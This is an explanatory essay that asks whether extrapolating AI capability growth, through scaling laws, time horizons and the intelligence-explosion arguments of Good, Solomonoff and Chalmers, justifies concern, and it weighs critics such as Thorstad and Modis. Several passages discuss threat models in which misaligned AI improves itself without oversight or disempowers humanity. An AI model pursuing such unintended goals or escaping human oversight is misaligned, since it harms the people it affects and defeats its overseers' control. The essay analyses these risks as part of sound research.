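# Whether extrapolating AI capability growth to very large scales is a sound basis for concern

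## What is the argument, and what is being extrapolated?

AI systems have become more capable as developers have made them larger and trained them with more data and computing power. Some people who worry about advanced AI extrapolate this growth to systems far more capable than today's and argue that such systems could do serious harm. Critics reply that no real growth continues forever and that AI progress will level off, perhaps well before systems become dangerous. The dispute is partly mathematical, about what shapes growth can take, and partly empirical, about which shape AI progress follows.

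Cotra (2026) gives a recent example of such a projection in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The essay followed an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Cotra argues that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability.

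### How a language model is trained, and what scale means

Most of these systems are language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets those values in two main stages.

The first is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A huge number of these adjustments produces a base model. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly this process, with other methods harnessing the intelligence it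 produces.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards successful outputs, such as code that passes its tests, by making similar outputs more likely. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. RL can matter a great deal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of the company's progress in that period to the later stages of training.

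"Scale" can refer to any of four quantities:

- the number of parameters;
- the amount of training data;
- training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model;
- the compute a model spends while answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro spends more of it than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and in return gives slower answers that are more often correct, as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* notes.

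Developers also find methods that improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a model needs less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's model with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and capability can rise with no increase in compute.

### Four measures of capability

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model, given the words before each one, assigns a probability of 0.2 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.1 to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (1.61, 0.69 and 2.30), which is 1.54. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, and the other words the same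 probabilities as before, would have a loss of 1.07. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

OpenAI has published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). These scores mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. The difference looks tiny, which is one reason nobody can read a model's abilities directly from its loss.

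A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, and it depends heavily on the tasks. In data from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on one set of competition-style mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a harder set. Models usually do badly on a new benchmark, then improve until their scores level off near 100%, or lower if the test contains errors. This is called saturation, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach it within one to three years. The test sets this limit, so models may keep improving after their scores level off.

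The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is an attempt to get around this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI uses models that have taken several of the tests to estimate how hard each test is relative to the others. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores about 158.6 in Epoch AI's list.

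An index of this kind includes gains from RL, which pretraining loss does not measure. Anthropic has a similar index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of its scores beside the models' pretraining losses. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, less than o1.

The last measure is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. David Rein of METR gives examples of the tasks in AXRP's *David Rein on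 METR Time Horizons*. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person seconds, writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal representations someone has scrambled takes about eight hours.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 can do half of everything a person does in two hours. The human times are those of someone new to the project. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for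 models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Four shapes of growth

The four columns below all start at 10. The steps could be years or units of compute.

| Step (x) | Linear: 10x | Power law: 10√x | Exponential: doubles each step | S-curve: ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 75 |
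| 8 | 80 | 28 | 1,280 | 564 |
| 12 | 120 | 35 | 20,480 | 954 |
| 16 | 160 | 40 | 327,680 | 997 |

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In a power law, the result multiplies by the same factor whenever x grows by a fixed factor; here, quadrupling x doubles the result. This power law has no ceiling, but it has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of input adds less than the one before. Raising the result from 10 to 20 takes three more steps, from 20 to 30 takes five, and from 30 to 40 takes seven.

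The S-curve, or sigmoid, has a ceiling, which is 1,000 in the formula used here, 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 2^(1−x)). Up to step 4, the curve is hard to tell from the exponential. Its inflection point, where it stops steepening and begins to flatten, comes between steps 7 and 8, at half the ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay that defends extrapolating AI trends, gives the example of the total number of cases in an epidemic. The total grows exponentially while there are plenty of people left to infect, then slows as fewer remain.

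Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. The plots in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show loss falling as a power law as each of these three inputs grows, so each further reduction of the same size requires a larger increase in the input. Many such formulas also include an irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly.

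A scaling law has compute on its horizontal axis, while a chart of time horizons has the date, so the two curves can have quite different shapes. If capability followed the square root of compute, as in the table, and compute quadrupled every year, capability would double every year. Someone who extrapolates a trend over time is therefore also assuming something about how the inputs behind it will change.

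### The argument for concern

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI capability has grown with scale.
2. It will go on growing, at least to some higher level.
3. At that level, AI systems could cause serious harm.
4. Safeguards may not be ready by then.

The conclusion is that there is reason for concern now, before anyone has built such systems. The first premise is a matter of record, although people disagree about how much the record covers. For example, Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated benchmark results greatly exceed what models achieve in real research work at OpenAI and Google. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which is the extrapolation.

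The third premise needs support beyond growth curves, because capability alone does not imply harm. A model that can find flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. Getting from capability to harm requires a premise about misuse, in which people direct a capable model to destructive ends, or about misalignment, in which the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In either case, the model also needs access to a target it can damage, and the target's defences have to fail. Rein says in the AXRP interview that METR tests software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the threats that most concern it depend on those skills. Such tests can establish that a model has a skill an attack would require, but not how likely the attack is.

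Senior people at the leading developers are openly unsure about the fourth premise. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Such limits would have little point if monitoring were sure to keep up. Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss but welcomes the idea of shared measures, and cites uncertainty about alignment as a reason to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) without human oversight.

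The second premise has two versions. In the *limit version*, capability grows without bound as scale does, so it eventually passes any given level, including the dangerous one. In the *threshold version*, capability will pass some finite level at which serious harm becomes possible, and what happens beyond that level is irrelevant. Suppose the dangerous level in the table is 500. The S-curve passes 500 before step 8 even though it has a ceiling, while the power law has no ceiling but reaches 500 only at step 2,500.

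### The objection from saturation

The objection is that every process that has ever looked exponential has run into some limit, and AI progress will too, because it depends on finite supplies of chips, electricity, data and money. On this view, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, rapid progress so far is no evidence that capability will reach the dangerous level before it flattens.

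This runs together three claims that call for different evidence:

- **Growth must end.** This follows from general facts about finite resources, and Astral Codex Ten grants it outright.
- **Growth will end soon.** This is a forecast, and anyone who makes it needs some account of what will stop AI progress and when. That all exponentials bend eventually does not place the bend in the next few years.
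- **Growth will end below the dangerous level.** This concerns the height of the ceiling, and so it also depends on where the dangerous level lies.

The first claim is enough to refute the limit version, taken literally. Only the third claim refutes the threshold version, and it doesn't follow from either of the other two. Growth could stop next year at a level that is already dangerous, or continue for decades without reaching a dangerous level. If the dangerous level in the table were 2,000 instead of 500, the same S-curve would never reach it.

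By November 2026 an OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to an overfeed.news report on Pachocki's post. That month METR published new test results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities, but weaker performance on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the proposed evaluations useful.

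## Does the concern depend on growth without limit?

Several well-known arguments about advanced AI involve infinity, either in an equation or in the word "singularity", which in mathematics means a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Almost none of the people who made these arguments thought machine intelligence would become infinite. Their conclusions require only a very large increase in capability, and most of them said so.

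### Where the infinity comes from

The basic idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and predicted that it would leave human intelligence far behind, which requires a large gap but not an infinite one.

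An actual infinity appeared twenty years later. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a community of computer scientists that gradually adds machines to its human members. Let c be the size of the community, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. The model has two equations:

- dc/dt = Rx. Spending adds machine researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper.
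- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. A larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years.

Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because the growth rate depends on the square of c, c grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite in a finite time. With R = 0.1, that takes about 11 years.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he based his forecast on a growth factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. This is a demanding version of the threshold argument. In his equations, the growth factor passes 100 only about six weeks before the infinity point, and by then a dollar must buy roughly 8,700 times as much computing as it did at the start. The growth factor reaches 10 more than a year before the infinity point, when a dollar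 must buy only about 87 times as much. So Solomonoff's finite target still depends on his equations holding very close to the point where he expected them to fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, gave a more literal version in 1996. He supposed that AIs doing the research double computing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the AIs now run twice as fast, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes this argument and notes that Yudkowsky had since marked his article obsolete.

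Later authors used similar mathematics. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and the curve becomes infinite at 18 months. But the danger Bostrom describes, a machine able to dominate the world, requires only a finite level of capability. Ray Kurzweil, who made the term "singularity" famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, wrote there that growth rates would be extreme but finite.

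The physicist Frank Tipler's argument comes closest to requiring infinity. He argued that the universe must end in a collapse involving an infinite series of events that only artificial intelligence could bring about. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers expects most physicists to question several of Tipler's steps, and adds that a machine with only human-level intelligence might be enough to bring these events about.

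### Chalmers's finite version

Chalmers, a philosopher, set out Good's argument in a form that makes its assumptions easy to find. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

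Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics limit speed and intelligence, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach them.

The third step rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He grants that one might reasonably doubt this "all the way to infinity", so he restricts it to a limited number of generations, perhaps 100. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold improvement, and each system can design a successor 10% better than itself, 49 generations are enough, and the argument doesn't require improvement to continue after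 that.

The concern depends far more on the proportionality thesis than on growth without limit. The table compares three sequences in which each generation improves on the last, starting with a 10% improvement.

| Improvement per generation | Ceiling (start = 1) | Generations to double | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | None | 8 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time | About 1.21 | Never | Never |
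| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation number) | None | About 620 | About 6 × 10^19 |

The second sequence, Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, levels off about 21% above its starting point. The third has no ceiling, but it would be no more dangerous in practice, because nobody will ever build 6 × 10^19 generations.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements, each half the size of the last, can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his premises already rule this out, since they require each generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. His reply is logically correct, but the question then becomes whether real systems satisfy that premise. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue and says he has no knockdown argument for the premise.

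Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It is also unclear that the difference in design ability was small, or that the machines Turing designed had any design ability. The example therefore gives little support for expecting 49 consecutive improvements of 10%.

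Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence is close to its ceiling, AI systems could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what the hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would be far more capable than any human institution, even if a human could have had each of its thoughts.

### What the critics deny

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's timetable in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011). According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that the software for human-level AI could come from only three places: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. They thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.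 One reason was the "complexity brake". In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they explain that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated.

Allen and Greaves's argument is about timing. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they allow that a singularity "might one day occur". Their argument is also less relevant to language models, which developers built without a detailed understanding of the brain.

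In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Theodore Modis, who studies growth processes, argues that every real exponential is part of an S-curve. He places the "knee", where growth begins to look explosive, at no more than about 13% of the curve's ceiling. At that point, an exponential that started out identical to the S-curve is about 15% above it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis concludes that growth after Kurzweil's knee can be only about one order of magnitude greater than the growth already achieved.

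This argument is more useful than the observation that exponentials end, because it estimates the ceiling. But the estimate depends on knowing where the knee is, and an exponential has no natural knee, because the point where the curve seems to take off depends on the chart's vertical scale. The 13% figure is also an upper bound on the knee's position, so taken alone it implies that at least an eightfold rise remains, and perhaps much more. And if the remaining growth is tenfold, it could still cause serious harm.

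François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to the idea of a mind improving itself in isolation. In "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), he argued that intelligence is always specialised to particular problems, and that most human ability comes from tools, culture and other people rather than from individual brains. He also argued that recursive self-improvement already exists in science, which produces better instruments and methods that scientists use to do more science. Yet by his account, exponentially growing resources have produced only roughly linear scientific progress. His argument is effective against a sudden explosion that starts from one clever program, but weaker against the threshold version of the concern, because linear progress also reaches any fixed level eventually, and because developers can give AI systems access to the same tools and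 culture.

A forum post, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, is unusual in comparing the ceiling on AI capability with the level that matters for the concern. It concedes that a limit reached only after AI has used up all the universe's resources would come "a bit too late for us". It places the ceiling near a very intelligent human who remembers all human knowledge, mainly because new knowledge has to come from slow experiments in the real world. One commenter also expects an S-curve, but one that levels off far above human level.

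### Thorstad's argument from research productivity

Thorstad questions the strong claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons for doubt. The one most relevant to self-improvement is that good ideas become harder to find.

1. An intelligence explosion requires rapid improvement to continue through many rounds of research.
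2. Research productivity, the progress that a fixed amount of research buys, usually falls as a field matures. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, much as someone fishing in a pond catches the least wary fish first.
3. The cause lies in the problem and not in the researcher. Replacing people with AI researchers doesn't put the easy fish back.
4. Even a modest fall in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds, so improvement will tend to slow.

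Good evidence supports the second step. Adjusted for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, lasted from 1971 to 2014 only because research inputs rose enough to offset an eighteen-fold drop in research productivity.

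The fourth step is less secure, because progress depends on the amount of research as well as its productivity, and in this scenario the AI systems being improved also do the research. Under Moore's law, a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, so an eighteen-fold drop in productivity means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. Suppose AI systems did all the research on improving themselves, and productivity fell at the same rate per doubling. Doublings of their capability would come faster and faster, even though each was harder than the last, if each one raised the amount of research they did per year by more than 15%, and would slow down if the increase was smaller.

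Thorstad gives reasons to expect the slower case. One is that bottlenecks limit overall speed. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth stays at the same speed, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Another is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But this evidence depends on the units used to measure performance. In chess, every 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in those odds.

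*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, replies to criticisms of this kind. It separates a weak form of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak form is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. It also gives a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur, which assumes by default that doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers.

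A commenter on the paper's announcement objected that running two copies of a system is not like hiring two people, since identical copies share the same ideas and blind spots. A co-author replied with the example of an imaginary researcher, Ava, whose copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring ordinary people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few copies might be as good as new colleagues but expected a whole company of Avas to do badly. Neither had data on how useful the copies would be, and the model's result depends heavily on what is assumed about this. The section "Can growth in inputs keep outrunning diminishing returns?" discusses current evidence on whether AI is now speeding up its own development enough to offset falling productivity.

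Thorstad's conclusion that diminishing productivity threatens AI progress also applies only to research that would have to carry AI many orders of magnitude further. He says diminishing productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. So if the dangerous level of capability is fairly close, AI could still reach it even if most of his argument is true.

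### The threshold reply stated formally

Let C(s) be capability at scale s, and let T be the level at which serious harm becomes possible. Suppose that C always rises with s and gets as close as one likes to a ceiling L without ever reaching it. There are two cases:

- If L is at or below T, capability never reaches T at any scale.
- If L is above T, there is a finite scale at which capability equals T. The concern then applies if developers can reach that scale.

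The threshold version therefore requires that L be greater than T and that C(s) be at least T for some reachable s. L doesn't have to be infinite, and even an infinite L wouldn't be enough if the scale required were out of reach, which it might be.

The formula C(s) = 100(1 − s^−0.1) is an invented example, where C is capability and s is scale as a multiple of the starting scale. Capability is 0 at s = 1 and has a ceiling of 100. It reaches a given level T when s = (1 − T/100)^−10. The last column is based on scale quadrupling every year.

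| Dangerous level T | Scale needed (start = 1) | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,024 | 5 |
| 60 | About 9,500 | 6.6 |
| 80 | About 9.8 million | 11.6 |
| 90 | 10 billion | 16.6 |
| 99 | 10^20 | 33.2 |
| 110 | Never reached | Never |

Returns diminish everywhere on this bounded curve. Getting from 0 to 60 takes a 9,500-fold increase in scale, and the next 30 points take a further millionfold increase. Whether the concern is sound still depends on T. If T is 60, the concern is pressing. If T is 90, the answer depends on whether anyone can keep quadrupling scale every year for more than 16 years. If T is 110, the concern is mistaken. Someone who knows only that growth has a ceiling can't tell which of these is true.

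The required scale is much more sensitive to the estimate of L when the target score is near the ceiling. If L were 95 instead of 100, reaching 60 would take about 22,000 times the starting scale, a little more than twice as much. Reaching 90 would take about 6 trillion times the starting scale, more than 600 times as much. With L at 100, halving the exponent from 0.1 to 0.05 squares every figure in the scale column, so reaching 60 would take about 90 million times the starting scale. An argument for concern is much more reliable when T is well below the estimated ceiling.

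### What limits can reveal about finite cases

If someone proved that capability tends to infinity as scale does, then by the definition of a limit, capability would exceed any given T at some finite scale. The proof might not show how large that scale is, as in the sequence above that needs 6 × 10^19 generations. To learn something about real systems, we also need a rate of convergence, meaning a bound on how far the quantity is from its limit at each scale.

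A proof that L is below T would settle the matter without any need to know how fast capability grows, because capability would be below T at every scale. Limit results are therefore more useful to a critic who can show that the ceiling is low than to a defender who can show that it is high.

A further problem arises when a property holds only at the limit. The philosopher of science John Norton distinguishes approximations from idealisations in "Approximation and Idealization" (2012). An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the real one. As a system grows without limit, its properties can approach values that differ from those of the infinite system. One of Norton's examples is a ball of radius 1 stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid.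 The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches about 2.36, but the shape it approaches is an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The infinite cylinder is therefore a bad idealisation of a very long ellipsoid, even though 2.36 is a good approximation of the ellipsoid's ratio.

A formula without a ceiling can likewise be a good approximation if people use it only over a suitable range. Thorstad mentions that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and there are about 8.3 billion people. Yet the formula predicted that population would reach 6 billion, twice its 1960 level, in 1996, and it did so within about three years of that date. The formula also predicted 12 billion in 2011, a level that population may never reach, since the projection Thorstad cites flattens out at around 11 billion.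 The formula was therefore useful for the first doubling despite its absurd infinity, but that success did not make it reliable for the second.

Research on AI also uses idealisations in Norton's sense. The best known is AIXI, an imaginary agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because it requires infinite computation.

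Some results about AIXI's method of prediction, which comes from Solomonoff, apply to finite sequences. If some program generates the data, the method's total expected error over an infinite sequence is at most a constant multiple of that program's length. This limits how many large mistakes the method can make in any finite part of the sequence. It doesn't show that a real computer can achieve the same accuracy. Hutter described a computable version restricted to programs of length l and running time t, but its computation per step grows roughly as t × 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10^301.

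Other features of AIXI are absent from any real agent. AIXI is separate from the world it reasons about, and because it is uncomputable, none of the programs it considers can contain an exact copy of AIXI. A physical AI system is part of the world, runs on hardware that it or someone else could alter, and may have to reason about those alterations. A proof about AIXI's behaviour therefore doesn't automatically apply to such a system.

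Yudkowsky defends the study of agents with unlimited computing power in an essay called "Methodology of unbounded analysis". He argues that if people can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, they are probably confused about the problem itself. His example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, and estimated that a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon's procedure made the problem clear, but it did not show when a computer would beat the world champion. That took until 1997 and depended on searching only some of the continuations and estimating the value of positions. Similarly, an analysis of an unlimited AI can identify a possible danger,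 but it can't show that a particular finite system will be capable of causing it.

### What the threshold version has to establish

The threshold reply succeeds against the objection that nothing grows forever. The objection refutes the claim that growth is endless, but Good, Solomonoff and Chalmers did not need that claim, and Solomonoff and Chalmers explicitly avoided it. Defenders who use the threshold reply must name the threshold T and show that AI can reach it, two tasks they could skip when they argued from growth without limit.

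T is difficult to name because the usual descriptions don't correspond to any measured scale. Nobody can locate Chalmers's comparison with a mouse on a chart of benchmark scores. AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad quotes, aim for two to three orders of magnitude above human intelligence, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Chalmers notes that changing the scale, for example to a logarithmic one, can make his argument fail. He therefore suggests replacing intelligence with specific abilities, such as programming, and asking which other abilities improve along with them. A threshold defined this way would be easier to test, because the claim that AI can find and exploit flaws in a particular kind of software is clearer than the claim that it is ten times as intelligent as a person.

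The choice of T also affects how much defenders must prove about harm. Thorstad discusses an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that relies on ordinary abilities, including hacking, social influence and making money, instead of godlike intelligence. AI can reach those abilities sooner than Chalmers's AI++, but it is harder to show that they would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Thorstad adds that slower growth would give people and rival AI systems more time to respond. He also notes that if the danger is distant, safety work done now may not fit the systems that eventually pose it.

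These demands are strongest when the feared outcome is human extinction. Someone worried about large-scale cybercrime can set T much lower and needs to show much less. The section "Could capability level off before it becomes dangerous?" covers where AI's actual ceilings lie relative to such levels.

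## Could capability level off before it becomes dangerous?

The threshold version of the argument fails if AI capability has a ceiling below the dangerous level. Four kinds of ceiling could have this effect:

- the laws of physics, which restrict how much computation a given amount of energy can pay for;
- training data, if models learn mainly from what people have written and so can't get far beyond what people know;
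- the task, since nobody can play a game better than perfectly or predict a chaotic system far ahead;
- the rest of the world, where slow experiments, factories and institutions may restrict what even a brilliant system can get done.

These ceilings could be at very different heights, and a low one matters only for the harms that depend on it.

### How much room physics leaves

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics clearly allows human-level intelligence. To estimate how much further AI could go, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use a measure called effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently the software uses it. They count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Their software estimate has four steps:

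1. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10^24 operations.
2. GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote, would take about 10^29 operations to train if it went as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 went beyond GPT-2.
3. If one of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would be learning 100,000 times more efficiently. That leaves room for at least five orders of magnitude of improvement.
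4. The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. These considerations add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17. The midpoint is 13.

The estimates for chips start from energy. Landauer's limit is the smallest amount of energy that erasing one bit of information can take.

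| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 13 | The four steps above |
| More efficient chips | About 6 | Today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule, and Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^19 |
| More chips, with power from Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold |
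| More chips, with power from space | About 9 more | Solar collectors capture all the energy the sun emits |

The total is about 33 orders of magnitude, or 24 without the power from space.

The figure for chip efficiency is the most certain because it rests on a physical law. But current kinds of chip can deliver only about two of the six orders of magnitude, while reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed six. The software figure is much less certain. It changes by one order of magnitude for every tenfold change in the assumed size of the training run, and most of it comes from a judgment about how far the brain falls short of an ideal learner. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say that progress could slow long before it reaches these limits.

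Even nine orders of magnitude, the low end for software alone, would be far more than the roughly four between the training compute of GPT-2 and GPT-4. But room for more compute doesn't guarantee room for much more capability. In the previous section's invented formula, 100(1 − s^−0.1), thirteen orders of magnitude would take capability from 0 to 95, but only to 78 if the exponent were −0.05. If the dangerous level were 90, it would be within physical reach only in the first case.

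### The case for a ceiling near human level

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that data will run out long before physics becomes a constraint. Suppose developers already train on a tenth of all books and web pages. Using the rest would give them only ten times as much data, which would yield just one more modest improvement if each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the data. Developers could record everyone on Earth with cameras and microphones, but according to the post, the recordings would probably add little because books already condense most of what people have learned. AI would then have to discover new things by experiment. It couldn't do this in a simulation of the world, because the simulation would contain only what its programmers already knew.

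One commenter replied that people learn from far less data than language models do, so better algorithms must be possible. The commenter also doubted that people are near the limits of intelligence, since neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The post's author agreed that algorithms were the weakest part of the case, but argued that even a perfect algorithm would eventually finish learning what people have written down.

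Some tasks have an inherent limit on performance. A method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items must, in the worst case, make at least 18.5 million comparisons to sort a million items. Bubble sort, a simple method, can need 500 billion. Merge sort, invented in 1945, never needs more than 19 million, so even a far more intelligent system could not find a method of this kind that improves on its worst case by more than 3%.

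Chaos limits prediction in a similar way, because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 20 days. The post concludes that even an AI a thousand times smarter than a person couldn't reliably outwit humanity, because its plans would soon go wrong. But people run businesses and fight wars in an unpredictable world by watching what happens and adjusting, and an AI that adjusts faster than its opponents has an advantage even if it can't see any further ahead.

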